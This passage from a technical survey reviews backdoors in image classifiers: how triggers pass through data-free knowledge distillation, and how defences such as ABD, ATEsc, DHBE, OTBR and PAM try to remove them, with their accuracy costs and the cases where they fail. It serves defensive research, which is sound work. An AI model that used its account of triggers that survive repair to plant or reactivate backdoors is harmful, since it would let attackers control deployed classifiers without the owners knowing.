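| Mean | 92.8% / 98.7% | 75.5% / 5.5% | 78.3% / 48.3% | 72.3% / 10.3% |

The students distilled on clean images were suspiciously weak. They averaged 75.5% accuracy with 10,000 real images, less than the ZSKT students, which had none. Micaelli and Storkey distilled between networks of the same two designs with only 2,000 real images and got 84.54%. They also made the student match the teacher's attention maps, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 9 points. A better-trained student might also have learned more of the backdoor, so this experiment alone is not strong evidence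 that clean images are safe. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) confirmed on ImageNet that four ordinary backdoors disappear in distillation on clean images, but also found a kind of backdoor that survives it.

It is hard to predict which backdoors ZSKT will copy. Hong and colleagues suggest that triggers spread across the image fail to transfer, and SIG fits this. But Blended is also a spread trigger, and it still worked 74.4% of the time. The Trojan watermark, which they also describe as distributed, transferred almost completely.

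Whether a backdoor transfers also depends on the dataset and the teacher. On traffic signs, ZSKT passed on every backdoor they tested, and the student's attack success rate for the BadNets grid was 99.5%, slightly above the teacher's. They suggest that low variety among the pictures in each class raises the risk. In a face recognition network, the Trojan watermark reached an attack success rate of 88.6% after very long training. When they used a deeper teacher on CIFAR-10, the BadNets grid hardly transferred, with a rate of 4.6%. But an owner can't rely on this, because the watermark still reached 54.5% in a student from the same set of tests.

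### How images without a trigger pass on the backdoor

The patches of a single picture contain no trigger, and no search could have added one because the researchers prepared the patches in advance. Even so, the attack success rate on the student was 100% for the Trojan watermark and 99.6% for the BadNets grid. The student otherwise received only the teacher's output probabilities, so the backdoor must have passed through them.

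Hong and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A patch of an unrelated picture belongs to none of the classes, so it gives the teacher little evidence for any of them. A texture that slightly resembles the trigger may then activate some of the same neurons and raise the probability of the target class. One such patch has little effect on the student, but over thousands of patches the student learns which textures raise that probability, and the real trigger is an extreme case of them. Hong and colleagues add that the watermark looks rather like random noise, which a distorted patch can easily resemble.

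To test this, they trained a simple classifier to tell the teacher's outputs on 9,000 triggered images from its outputs on 10,000 clean ones, then applied it to the teacher's outputs on the patches. It flagged three to four times as many patches for the watermark as for one of the invisible triggers, which does not transfer. This fits the explanation, although the test compared only two backdoors. The classifier also uses only the teacher's outputs, so it can't show what in a patch produced them. The same test gave no clear result for the generators' images, and the researchers left the question open.

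If the probabilities carry the backdoor, an owner could give the student only the teacher's top class for each image. When Asano and Saeed tried this for other reasons, accuracy fell from 93.32% to 91.89% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.69% to 60.75% on CIFAR-100. Some evidence from language models suggests it could help. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that a backdoor which makes a model refuse requests can pass to a student through the teacher's full probabilities, but passes weakly or not at all through text sampled from the teacher. Hong and colleagues used full probabilities, so their experiments don't settle whether this would work for images. It would not help with any patch for which the target class is the teacher's top class.

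### ABD, part one: shuffling the teacher's channels

Anti-Backdoor Data-Free distillation (ABD) is an addition to existing data-free methods. Its first part aims to keep images that activate the backdoor out of the student's training. It is based on a detection method from *Randomized Channel Shuffling*, by Cai, Zhang and colleagues. The defender copies the teacher and randomly reorders the channels in the last few layers (five in these experiments). An ordinary picture activates many channels, so the shuffled copy usually predicts a different class from the teacher. A trigger strongly activates only a few channels, and its effect may survive the shuffling. An image is therefore suspicious if both models predict the same class.

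Hong and colleagues score each image by

score(x) = log D( T̃(x) ‖ T(x) )

where T̃ is the shuffled teacher, and a low score is suspicious. In one test, a randomly chosen triggered image scored lower than a randomly chosen clean one 98.4% of the time.

With ZSKT and CMI, the defender changes what the search for images maximises. The new objective is

D( T(x) ‖ S(x) ) + α · φ(x) · D( T(x) ‖ T̃(x) )

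where φ(x) is 1 if the teacher and its shuffled version predict the same class and 0 if they don't. The number α sets the strength of the defence. For most images φ is 0 and nothing changes. For a suspicious image, the second term pushes the search towards images on which the shuffled teacher answers differently. In practice, T̃ combines three shuffled copies, because a single shuffle is unreliable.

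The patches already exist, so the defender cannot control how they are made. ABD keeps suspicious patches to avoid shrinking the training set, but divides the error on them by α so that the student learns less from them.

Some shuffles fail to separate triggered images from clean ones, and the owner has no triggered images to check them with. ABD therefore first distils without protection and stores some of the substitute images. If the backdoor has influenced these images, a small group of them should have unusually low scores. The owner accepts a shuffle if more than 2% of the images score over three standard deviations below the mean, and otherwise tries again, up to eight times. In the researchers' tests, about 22% of shuffles qualified. If the tries are independent, all eight would fail about one time in seven.

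Hong and colleagues relied on knowledge of the triggers to set the 2% limit. They justified it by measuring how well the accepted shuffles recognised the Trojan watermark and the BadNets grid, two of the triggers on which they then report results.

### ABD, part two: finding a disturbance and training it away

The second part deals with whatever the student has learned despite the first. Near the end of training, the defender looks for one disturbance δ that, added to every image, changes the student's outputs as much as possible. The defender then trains the student to ignore it:

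minimise over θ:  max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of  (1/n) · Σ D( S(xᵢ) ‖ S(xᵢ + δ) )

Here θ stands for the student's weights, x₁ to xₙ are substitute images, and ε limits the size of the disturbance δ. A trigger that works on any image is a good candidate for δ, so reducing the student's response to the worst disturbance should weaken the backdoor. Distillation from the teacher continues at the same time, which helps maintain accuracy.

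This is an adaptation of i-BAU, one of the repairs that Lin and colleagues tested with 5% of the clean training data. *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient* (2021) introduced i-BAU and reports that it can work with as few as 100 clean images. ABD uses substitute images instead of clean ones and compares the student's outputs only with each other, so it needs no labels. But the formula has a single δ for all images, so it cannot directly represent a trigger that changes from image to image.

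### What ABD achieves and what it costs

With ABD, the mean attack success rate of the ZSKT students fell from 48.3% to 10.3%. The BadNets grid backdoor almost disappeared. The Trojan watermark, Blended and small Trojan square backdoors still worked more than 20% of the time, and the small Trojan square succeeded on a third of the images.

ABD lowered mean accuracy by about 6 points. Some of that loss brought no benefit, because accuracy fell by 5.7 points for the SIG backdoor and 11.3 points for the second invisible one, neither of which plain ZSKT had passed on. With the deeper teacher, ABD lowered accuracy from 84.2% to 76.9%, and the attack success rate of the BadNets grid rose from 4.6% to 10.7%. The extra computing time was negligible in the one case timed, where ZSKT took 1.03 times as long with ABD as without it.

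Most of the accuracy loss comes from the distillation itself. The teachers averaged 92.8%, the ZSKT students 78.3% and the protected students 72.3%. The student's smaller size should account for only about 3 points of the loss, judging by Micaelli and Storkey's results with real training data. Every protected student was at least 15 points less accurate than its teacher, so ABD would fail all ten tests under Lin and colleagues' rule, which allows a loss of 10 points. That standard is harsh for a method meant to protect people who need a smaller network anyway, but it is the relevant one for an owner who only wants to remove a backdoor.

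The results differ with the source of the images:

| Images and trigger | Without ABD | With ABD |
|---|---|---|
| CMI, Trojan watermark | 89.1% / 99.0% | 79.8% / 8.0% |
| CMI, BadNets square | 88.3% / 95.9% | 83.2% / 6.0% |
| Single picture, Trojan watermark | 82.3% / 100% | 62.3% / 21.8% |
| Single picture, BadNets grid | 79.8% / 99.6% | 78.2% / 14.5% |

CMI gave the most accurate students both before and after ABD. With the watermark, ABD lowered accuracy by 9.3 points for CMI and 4.5 for ZSKT, although Hong and colleagues write that the loss was smallest with CMI. CMI is also very sensitive to its settings, so the researchers kept those its developers had published for this dataset and pair of networks. An owner with a different classifier would have no published settings to copy.

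The researchers ran each of ABD's two parts alone with ZSKT. For this test, they switched off the selection of shuffles to show what happens when a shuffle fails.

| Defence | BadNets, grid | Trojan, watermark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.7% / 87.8% | 82.7% / 93.9% |
| Shuffling only | 67.2% / 0.3% | 79.0% / 57.0% |
| Disturbance only | 68.3% / 76.2% | 79.7% / 44.1% |
| Both | 68.3% / 0.7% | 78.2% / 22.5% |

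Shuffling alone removed the grid but left the watermark working on more than half the images. Training away a disturbance worked somewhat better on the watermark but barely affected the grid. Hong and colleagues explain that the grid was not the disturbance with the strongest effect on the student, so the search found something else. Combining the two methods worked much better on the watermark than either alone.

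ABD does not always use both parts. The defender uses shuffling if an acceptable shuffle exists, and uses the second part if none does or if the extra security seems worth the lost accuracy, which averages about 5 points according to the poster by Hong and colleagues. In their experiments, the researchers measured how much shuffling reduced clean accuracy, and restarted without it if the loss was large. The results in the last column of the main table therefore depend partly on labelled images, which the intended user lacks.

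### Teachers that mislead the distillation

The attackers behind the 2023 backdoors did not consider distillation. In *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, a separate team (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied teachers trained to be accurate on one kind of image and to give very different answers on another. Developers can use such training to protect a network from being copied. If the second kind consists of ordinary pictures with a trigger added, the training creates a backdoor.

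These teachers draw the generator towards the wrong images in two ways. Many data-free methods, such as DeepInversion, match the teacher's stored statistics, which here describe a mixture of both kinds of image. The search for disagreement also pushes the generator this way, because training has made the teacher's outputs on the two kinds as different as possible. When the second kind was handwritten and printed digits, the synthetic images visibly mixed digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The student then has to learn two conflicting sets of outputs, which reduces its accuracy on ordinary pictures. However, a backdoor can also transfer under the basic ZSKT method, which doesn't match stored statistics.

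Hong, Chen and colleagues tested four triggers on CIFAR-10 with three data-free methods. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the student's attack success rate was at least 99.9%. This slightly overstates the danger, because four of those students were only 10% accurate, the level of guessing, and probably put every picture in the target class, with or without a trigger. The other seven were between 46% and 72% accurate, so they had clearly learned something besides the backdoor. The SIG trigger transferred, although ZSKT had not passed it on in a 2023 paper. The two papers' methods differ, but an owner cannot safely assume that distillation will remove a trigger spread across the image.

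The same paper tests ABD, which other researchers developed, by running its published code on top of CMI. Against Blended, the student's attack success rate was 99.9% without ABD and 98.1% with both parts of it, while accuracy fell from 50.5% to 16.4%. Against SIG, the attack success rate stayed at 100% and accuracy fell from 46.0% to 37.8%. The researchers were comparing ABD with their own defence, and they accept that ABD works against conventional backdoors. Its failure here shows that it depends heavily on how the attacker trained the teacher.

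Their own defence, ATEsc, sorts the synthetic images by how easily a small, deliberately chosen disturbance changes the teacher's answer. In these teachers, ordinary pictures lie close to the boundaries between classes and their predictions change easily, whereas triggered pictures lie far from any boundary. The student learns the teacher's answers on the fragile images only. On the stable ones, training pushes its answers away from the teacher's:

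loss = D_fragile − min( 1, λ · D_stable )

D_fragile and D_stable are the average divergences between teacher and student on the fragile and stable images, and λ sets the strength of the second term. The cap of 1 stops that term from dominating the training. Learning from the fragile images alone usually improved accuracy but left most of the backdoors almost fully active, so the second term is responsible for most of the removal.

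Averaged over the 12 combinations, ATEsc left an attack success rate of about 29% and an accuracy of about 63%, compared with about 90% for the teachers. The results also varied greatly between repeated runs. For the BadNets grid with one of the methods, the mean attack success rate was 68.5% with a standard deviation of 47 points, so the defence worked in some runs and failed almost completely in others.

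## Distillation with trigger suppression: the DHBE method

ABD and ATEsc limit what a new student learns from a backdoored teacher, but the student ends up much less accurate than the teacher. In Data-free Holistic Backdoor Erasing (DHBE), Yan and colleagues instead start with a student that is an exact copy of the backdoored network. Distillation on synthetic images keeps the copy accurate while a second process trains it to ignore small patches. On CIFAR-10, the repaired networks lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, the experiments used only patch triggers, which the method is designed to suppress.

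### The loss and the meaning of λ

Two generators train against the student. The image generator works like the one in ZSKT and makes pictures on which the teacher and the student disagree. The trigger generator makes small patches that change the student's output as much as possible. The student minimises the average, over generated pictures x and patches p, of

Σ |Tᵢ(x) − Sᵢ(x)| + λ · Σ |Sᵢ(x) − Sᵢ(x + p)|

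Tᵢ and Sᵢ are the teacher's and student's scores for class i, before conversion to probabilities, and x + p is the picture with the patch added. The first sum is the distillation, and the second is a penalty on reacting to the patch. Like the second part of ABD, the penalty needs no labels and no guess about the target class.

The number λ sets how much the penalty counts, and Yan and colleagues use 0.1 by default. At that value, a patch that shifts the student's scores by a total of 20 adds 2 to the loss, as much as if the student's scores on the unpatched picture differed from the teacher's by a total of 2. If λ were extremely large, a student that gives every picture the same scores would have the lowest loss, because no patch could change its scores.

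The two terms conflict over the real trigger, because the first rewards the student for switching to the target class as the teacher does and the second penalises it for switching. As a simplified case, suppose the image generator puts the trigger into a share q of its pictures, while the trigger generator produces it every time. The gradient of an absolute difference is the same size however large the difference is, so the two terms do not balance at an intermediate point. The student loses the backdoor if q is below λ and keeps it if q is above. With λ at 0.1, removal works as long as fewer than one in ten generated pictures contains the trigger. That seems likely, because the image generator has to make whole pictures and the trigger generator makes only patches.

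### One round of training

1. The image generator turns 128 lists of random numbers into 128 pictures, and the trigger generator makes 128 patches of 5 by 5 pixels.
2. The program adds each patch to a picture at a random position.
3. The teacher scores the plain pictures, and the student scores both the plain and the patched ones. The student's weights then change by one step to reduce the loss.
4. The program repeats the first three steps twice more with new pictures and patches.
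5. On another new batch, the image generator's weights change by one step to increase the disagreement between teacher and student.
6. The trigger generator's weights change by one step to increase the student's reaction to the patches.

The teacher stays fixed throughout training. A full run has 15,000 rounds, in which the student takes 45,000 steps and trains on about 5.8 million generated pictures. The student's learning rate starts at 0.1 and is divided by 10 after 60% of the run and again after 80%. In the fine-tuning experiments, a rate of only 0.02 severely reduced accuracy. DHBE can probably use a higher rate because the student is continually trained to match the teacher on new pictures. The repair took about six hours on one GPU, whereas CLP takes a few seconds on a CPU.

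### How much a trigger changes a picture

A network has to react to some changes in a picture, or it could not tell a cat from a dog. DHBE assumes that the trigger changes a picture much less than a change of class does:

distance(source class, source class with trigger) ≪ distance(source class, target class)

Yan and colleagues use the earth mover's distance. For two classes, such as cats and dogs, this measure pairs every picture of a cat with a picture of a dog so that the total change in pixel values is as small as possible. The distance between the classes is the average change per pair. For a trigger, the distance is the total change it makes to a picture.

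A 5 by 5 colour patch covers 75 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture and can change each by at most 1, so it changes the picture by at most 75 units. Yan and colleagues estimate that the two closest classes, cats and dogs, are about 283 units apart. The table applies their formulas to several triggers. The strengths of the stripes and the watermark are examples chosen for this report.

| Change to a CIFAR-10 picture | Size in units |
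|---|---|
| 3 by 3 colour patch | at most 27 |
| Message hidden in the two lowest bits of every value | at most 36 |
| 5 by 5 colour patch | at most 75 |
| 7 by 7 colour patch | at most 147 |
| SIG stripes, 20 brightness levels out of 255 | at most 170 |
| From cats to dogs | about 283 |
| 10 by 10 colour patch | at most 300 |
| Watermark at 10% opacity | at most 307 |
| SIG stripes, 40 brightness levels out of 255 | at most 341 |
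| Average pair of classes | about 870 |

Small patches change an image by much less than the distance between cats and dogs, but some spread triggers may change it by as much or more. The watermark's limit assumes that every value differs by the full range, so a real watermark would change the image less.

### Small details, similar faces and large patches

The distance between two classes is an average over many pictures, so a single picture can be much closer to another class. For example, closing the gaps in a handwritten 3 turns it into an 8 and might take only 20 pixels, while the estimated distance between sevens and nines, the closest pair of digits, is 169. On a small photograph of a speed limit sign, a 5 by 5 patch might cover most of the digit that distinguishes 30 from 80. A network that gives the same answer whatever patch is there cannot classify the sign reliably. Yan and colleagues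 did not test DHBE on digits or traffic signs.

They acknowledge that the assumption may fail in tasks such as face recognition, where classes are more alike. To test this, they trained networks to recognise 100 randomly chosen people from the VGGFace2 dataset. DHBE lowered accuracy by 0.53 points for a 3 by 3 trigger and 0.91 points for a 5 by 5 trigger. This is reassuring, but 100 random people are easier to tell apart than several thousand, or than members of one family.

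Patch size is another problem, because the owner wants the generator's patches to be at least as large as the trigger but does not know the trigger's size. In a test with several trigger sizes, a generator making 7 by 7 patches removed every backdoor and lowered accuracy by about one point. But 10 by 10 patches can change a picture by more than the distance between cats and dogs, so training the student to ignore them could damage its accuracy. Yan and colleagues argue that a trigger this large would be too obvious to escape notice, but this holds only if a person looks at the pictures, and many classifiers run unattended.

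### Spread triggers and the limits of a patch generator

In its general form, the penalty covers spread triggers too. It requires the student to give the same output for a picture x and any picture x′ whose total difference from x is below a limit ε. With ε at 75, this includes a message hidden in the lowest bits of the whole picture. A random change within that limit would almost never resemble the trigger, and there are too many possible changes to try them all, so Yan and colleagues use the trigger generator to search for the most harmful ones. But the generator searches only among patches, so the penalty as implemented does not cover the hidden message.

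A generator could instead produce a pattern as large as the picture, and the paper includes a design for one. To stay within 75 units, such a pattern could change each value by only about 6 of 255 brightness levels. That would be enough for the hidden message but not for SIG stripes of 20 levels. Like DeepInspect's generator, this one does not use the picture, so it cannot reproduce a WaNet warp or an Input-aware trigger.

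Training the student to ignore patches might also weaken its response to other triggers, but Yan and colleagues do not test this. In their conclusion, they describe DHBE as a solution for patch backdoors.

### Results on patch triggers

The main experiments use the nine CIFAR-10 networks from the comparison with fine-tuning and NAD. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate.

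| Attack and patch size | Before repair | After DHBE |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 2 by 2 | 94.75% / 100.00% | 94.05% / 0.02% |
| BadNets, 3 by 3 | 95.02% / 100.00% | 94.46% / 0.12% |
| BadNets, 5 by 5 | 95.11% / 100.00% | 94.24% / 0.00% |
| Clean-label, 2 by 2 | 94.85% / 46.32% | 94.19% / 0.14% |
| Clean-label, 3 by 3 | 95.04% / 93.45% | 94.11% / 1.17% |
| Clean-label, 5 by 5 | 95.25% / 100.00% | 94.45% / 4.48% |
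| Trojan, 2 by 2 | 94.56% / 56.20% | 93.96% / 4.39% |
| Trojan, 3 by 3 | 95.00% / 89.91% | 94.40% / 2.88% |
| Trojan, 5 by 5 | 94.93% / 99.91% | 94.56% / 1.13% |
| Mean | 94.95% / 87.31% | 94.27% / 1.59% |

DHBE used the same settings for all nine networks. Its highest attack success rate was 4.48%, for the clean-label trigger that fine-tuning had left at 96.41%. Accuracy fell by 0.37 to 0.93 points, compared with an average of about 4 points for fine-tuning and NAD, which had 2,000 clean images. Fine-tuning did better than DHBE on the two smaller Trojan patches, with attack success rates of 0.09% and 0.17%.

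Yan and colleagues define attack success more narrowly than most researchers do. They count only images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger, so ordinary misclassifications into the target class don't count as successes. For a ten-class network with 94% accuracy, this probably lowers the measured success rate by about half a percentage point.

The backdoors were also weakly implanted. Each attack used 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the CIFAR-10 training set, compared with BackdoorBench's default of 10%. Two of the 2 by 2 triggers worked only about half the time even before the repair. In the Trojan networks, the attack retrained only the final layer.

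Further tests with a 3 by 3 BadNets patch gave similar results. With each of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes as the target, DHBE left at most 2.74% attack success and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ResNet-34 and two wide residual networks, attack success after DHBE was between 0.26% and 1.42%. The results with cat and dog as targets are the most relevant to the distance assumption, and both were good. But the paper reports only overall accuracy, which would hardly change if the repaired network confused cats with dogs slightly more often.

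The table shows the results on other datasets, all with BadNets triggers. The last column is for generative distribution modelling, which was again given 1,000 clean images and the correct target class.

| Dataset and patch size | Before repair | After DHBE | Generative distribution modelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 3 by 3 | 77.30% / 99.99% | 76.06% / 0.66% | 76.00% / 0.12% |
| CIFAR-100, 5 by 5 | 77.29% / 99.83% | 75.17% / 2.58% | 76.11% / 0.04% |
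| Mini-ImageNet, 3 by 3 | 68.61% / 98.56% | 66.61% / 1.18% | 68.05% / 0.06% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5 by 5 | 68.51% / 99.15% | 64.29% / 2.60% | 68.31% / 0.10% |
| VGGFace2, 3 by 3 | 96.85% / 99.97% | 96.32% / 6.49% | 96.43% / 0.00% |
| VGGFace2, 5 by 5 | 96.75% / 99.97% | 95.84% / 0.01% | 96.06% / 0.00% |

The largest accuracy loss was 4.22 points, on Mini-ImageNet with the 5 by 5 trigger. This is proportionally no worse than the result on CIFAR-10, since the number of mistakes rose by about 13% in both cases. With the 3 by 3 trigger, the loss on Mini-ImageNet was 2 points. The two Mini-ImageNet networks started out about equally accurate and were repaired in the same way, so the difference comes from either the backdoor itself or chance variation between runs. The paper gives only one result for each network, which is not enough to tell which.

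The 6.49% score for faces counts only faces that the network recognises correctly without the trigger, so the patch caused every one of these errors. An attacker trying to pass as the target person would succeed with about one face in 15.

### How much the penalty contributes

Yan and colleagues also distilled a large number of backdoored networks without the penalty or the trigger generator. The students' attack success rate averaged 50% and reached 98%, whereas with DHBE it was close to zero.

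In a separate test on the BadNets network with a 3 by 3 trigger, they varied λ and found that any value from 0.01 to 0.2 removed the backdoor and preserved accuracy. Varying the learning rate over the same range also had little effect. This tolerance helps an owner who cannot measure attack success, but the tests establish it only for patches on CIFAR-10.

When λ was zero, so that the loss did not penalise the backdoor, attack success still fell from 100% to 8.9%. Yan and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation. The program still passes patched pictures through the student, and its normalisation layers include them in their stored statistics. Suppose a channel outputs 0 for ordinary pictures and 10 for triggered ones. If 0.6% of the pictures contain the trigger, the channel's standard deviation is about 0.77, and normalisation turns the response to a triggered picture into about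 13. If half of the pictures contain it, the standard deviation is 5 and the normalised response is 1, which weakens the backdoor.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. Some triggers fail to transfer even in ordinary distillation, and this may be one of them. If so, the penalty may account for only the last 9 points of the reduction in this network. The tests on many triggers are better evidence that DHBE as a whole does more than ordinary distillation.

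### Pasting the trigger several times

NAD's poor result with four and nine patches came from a larger test in which Yan and colleagues compared six repair methods on the three BadNets networks. The table gives mean attack success rates over the three patch sizes.

| Repair | One trigger | Four triggers | Nine triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2.24% | 31.14% | 60.50% |
| Fine-pruning | 29.58% | 85.45% | 99.32% |
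| NAD | 3.57% | 40.11% | 62.24% |
| Neural Cleanse | 8.66% | 39.44% | 72.12% |
| Generative distribution modelling | 0.41% | 3.32% | 11.63% |
| DHBE | 0.05% | 0.28% | 1.20% |

After fine-tuning, an attacker who pasted the trigger once would almost always fail, but one who pasted it nine times would succeed more than half the time. Pasting extra copies requires no access to the network or knowledge of the repair. Generative distribution modelling resisted repeated triggers much better than Neural Cleanse, probably because it trains the network against a range of triggers instead of one, but nine copies of the 5 by 5 trigger still succeeded 16.15% of the time.

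Yan and colleagues did not include a clean network, so the table does not show how much nine patches would mislead one. Nine 5 by 5 patches cover more than a fifth of a CIFAR-10 picture and could cause mistakes by hiding the object. But those mistakes would not all favour the target class, and DHBE's rate of 1.20% shows that covering this much of the picture need not produce that class. The high rates for the other methods must therefore come mostly from what remains of the backdoor.

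The result for DHBE is also better than its training would guarantee. Nine such patches can change a picture by 675 units, but the student trained against only one patch of at most 75. Yan and colleagues compared the networks' activity on clean and triggered pictures, both in the last convolutional layer and at the output. The trigger changed this activity less after DHBE than after any other repair.

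### Backdoors that return after a repair

Another way to check for traces of a backdoor is to see how quickly the network relearns it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, applied five repairs, including ANP and i-BAU, to networks with BadNets, Blended, SSBA and clean-label backdoors. They then trained the repaired networks on 1,000 images for five passes. The number of these images that contained the trigger was less than 1% of the number used to plant the backdoor, or fewer than 25 for a CIFAR-10 network with 5% poisoning.

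The backdoors came back after each of the five repairs. Attack success recovered by about 82% on average after ANP and about 85% after FST, a fine-tuning method. Clean networks did not pick up the backdoor from the same training, so the repaired networks must have kept something that made it easy to relearn. Training a repaired network on new pictures is therefore riskier than training a clean one, especially if some of the pictures come from strangers.

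An attacker may not need to retrain the network. Min and colleagues found that an additional small perturbation, computed for each picture, could reactivate the backdoor in repaired networks. It raised the attack success rate on triggered pictures by an average of 66 percentage points but had little effect on ordinary pictures or on clean networks. Perturbations computed for one repair method had an average success rate of 32.1% on networks repaired with another.

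Min and colleagues found that one repair lasted, which was fine-tuning the backdoored network on pictures with the real trigger and correct labels. On ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, further training after this repair raised the attack success rate only from 1.34% to 2.22%. A defender does not have the real trigger, so the repair is useful only as a benchmark.

To find out why the other repairs did not last, they mixed the weights of the backdoored and the repaired network:

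mixed weights = (1 − t) · backdoored weights + t · repaired weights

The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. For the ordinary repairs, attack success had risen above 20% by the time the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. For the repair that used the real trigger, attack success stayed low until the backdoored network's share passed 80%. Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs stop too soon, at weights where the backdoor no longer works but which are still close to weights where it does.

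Their remedy, path-aware minimisation (PAM), calculates each training step at a point slightly nearer to the backdoored network, where the backdoor is stronger, so that the step moves the weights further from that network. On ResNet-18 with 5% poisoning, PAM left an attack success rate of 2.24%, which rose to 4.55% after the extra training, and accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. On Tiny ImageNet, attack success was 7.48% after the extra training, and the repair lowered accuracy by almost 5 points. PAM uses clean images and reconstructed triggers. On CIFAR-10, Min and colleagues also chose different step sizes for different attacks, which an owner could not do.

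*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) uses a similar idea. Its method, D3, moves the network's weights away from their original values. This slightly reduces accuracy, but the method remained effective when half of the training data was poisoned. In one experiment, D3 used 2,500 synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10 instead of real ones. These came from a diffusion model, an image generator that must be trained on real images, so even this version is not data-free for an owner who has only the classifier.

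Min and colleagues did not test any data-free repair, so it is unknown whether a backdoor would return after DHBE. One reason for concern is that BTI-DBF, which trains on reconstructed triggers, was less durable in their tests than the repair that used the real trigger, and DHBE also relies on a generator to find triggers. However, DHBE trains for much longer than most fine-tuning and at a higher learning rate, which may take the student further from its starting weights. The repeated-trigger test cannot settle the question because it measures how the network responds now, not how easily it would relearn the backdoor.

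### A second generator for whole pictures, and the lack of outside tests

*A New Data-Free Backdoor Removal Method via Adversarial Self-Knowledge Distillation* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2024) combines elements of DHBE and ABD. As in DHBE, the student starts as a copy of the backdoored network, and the original serves as a fixed teacher. Two generators with the same design produce the training images, one making clean samples and the other poisoned ones. Like ABD, the method shuffles channels during distillation.

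This method differs from DHBE mainly in its second generator, which makes complete poisoned samples instead of small patches. In principle, that generator could therefore imitate a trigger that spreads over the picture or varies with it. Li and colleagues designed the method for small connected devices that run networks downloaded from the cloud. They report that it made networks much more resistant to five sophisticated attacks on two datasets, kept accuracy high and outperformed existing methods.

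The detailed evidence for DHBE comes from Yan and colleagues, who developed it. Lin and colleagues list it among the data-free defences, but CLP was the only other data-free method they ran. Phan and colleagues, writing a year after DHBE appeared, describe CLP as the only truly data-free defence that repairs a finished network. So neither comparison shows how DHBE would perform against Blended, WaNet, SSBA or the Input-aware attack. Yan and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could test DHBE on backdoored networks from BackdoorBench, which already include all four attacks.

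## Unlearning random noise and merging two models: the OTBR method

DHBE takes hours because its student trains on millions of generated pictures. Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR), which Lin and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in April 2025, takes about three seconds and needs no generator. The defender uses random noise to choose which channels to prune, then averages the pruned network with the original to recover accuracy. OTBR succeeded in all 16 of its developers' main tests. But when another team tried it on larger images in 2026, all four standard backdoors still worked more than 90% of the time.

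### Ranking channels with random noise

OTBR begins with unlearning, as RNP does, but uses noise instead of clean images. The defender generates images whose pixel values are random numbers between 0 and 1, and gives each one a random label. The defender then adjusts the weights θ of the backdoored network to maximise

average over noise images x and random labels y of error( f(x; θ), y )

By default this takes 20 steps with 256 noise images each, or 5,120 images in total. The defender then measures how far the weights of each channel have moved. Lin and colleagues call a channel a neuron, so the measure is called neuron weight change (NWC):

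NWC = Σ | weight after unlearning − weight before |

The sum runs over all the weights of one channel. If a channel has three weights and unlearning moves them by 0.3, 0.1 and 0, its NWC is 0.4. The defender discards the unlearned network, returns to the original one and prunes the 5% of channels with the highest NWC.

NWC is a sum, not an average, so a channel with many weights can score highly even if each weight changes only slightly. In PreAct-ResNet18, a first-layer channel has 27 weights and a channel in the last convolutional layer has 4,608. A single ranking of all channels probably therefore favours later layers.

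### Why noise might expose a backdoor

NWC comes from the same group's earlier repair method, which needs clean images. In *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the channels whose weights change most when a backdoored network unlearns clean images also tend to change most when it unlearns triggered ones. A defender could therefore find the backdoor's channels without having the trigger. They checked this against trigger-activated change, a measure Zheng and colleagues introduced with CLP, and NWC picked out more of the channels that respond to the trigger than the rankings used by fine-pruning, CLP, ANP and RNP.

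They attribute the correlation to channel activity. In a backdoored network, triggered pictures make some channels much more active than clean pictures do. Unlearning triggered pictures lowers this activity, which disables the backdoor. Unlearning clean pictures raises it further, which drowns out ordinary features and lowers accuracy. The changes affect the same channels in opposite directions, but NWC doesn't measure direction.

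OTBR replaces the clean images with noise. Lin and colleagues plot the NWC from noise against the NWC from triggered images for BadNets and Blended, using only the last convolutional layer. They describe the correlation as positive but give no coefficient.

Lin and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for why unlearning random noise works. In the first few steps, unlearning noise lowers both accuracy and attack success, while unlearning clean images lowers only accuracy. After more steps, both lead to low accuracy and high attack success. They infer that the two kinds of unlearning change the weights in similar ways.

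That inference is weak, because networks with different weights can behave alike. A CIFAR-10 network that assigned every picture to the target class would also have low accuracy, about 10%, and an attack success rate of 100%. Both kinds of unlearning ruin the network, but they may have nothing else in common.

### What pruning costs without fine-tuning

Pruning tests the ranking more directly. The table shows clean accuracy, followed by attack success rate, for four PreAct-ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The third column shows results from OTBR's first stage alone. The last column comes from the group's earlier paper, where the researchers ranked channels with clean images and pruned until attack success was almost zero. The scores before repair are identical in the two papers, so the networks are probably the same.

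| Attack | Before repair | Noise ranking, 5% pruned | Clean-image ranking, pruned until the backdoor is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32% / 95.03% | 84.98% / 1.56% | 69.53% / 0.00% |
| Blended | 93.47% / 99.92% | 69.08% / 4.71% | 76.13% / 0.00% |
| LF | 93.19% / 99.28% | 54.15% / 0.83% | 76.41% / 0.00% |
| SSBA | 92.88% / 97.86% | 40.58% / 0.02% | 74.55% / 0.00% |

Pruning with the noise ranking reduced attack success below 5% in all four networks, but mean accuracy fell from about 93% to 62%. The SSBA network lost more than half of its correct answers. The low attack success is weak evidence that the ranking found the backdoor, since heavy damage elsewhere in the network might also stop the trigger from working. The comparison would be more convincing if it included a network with 5% of its channels pruned at random.

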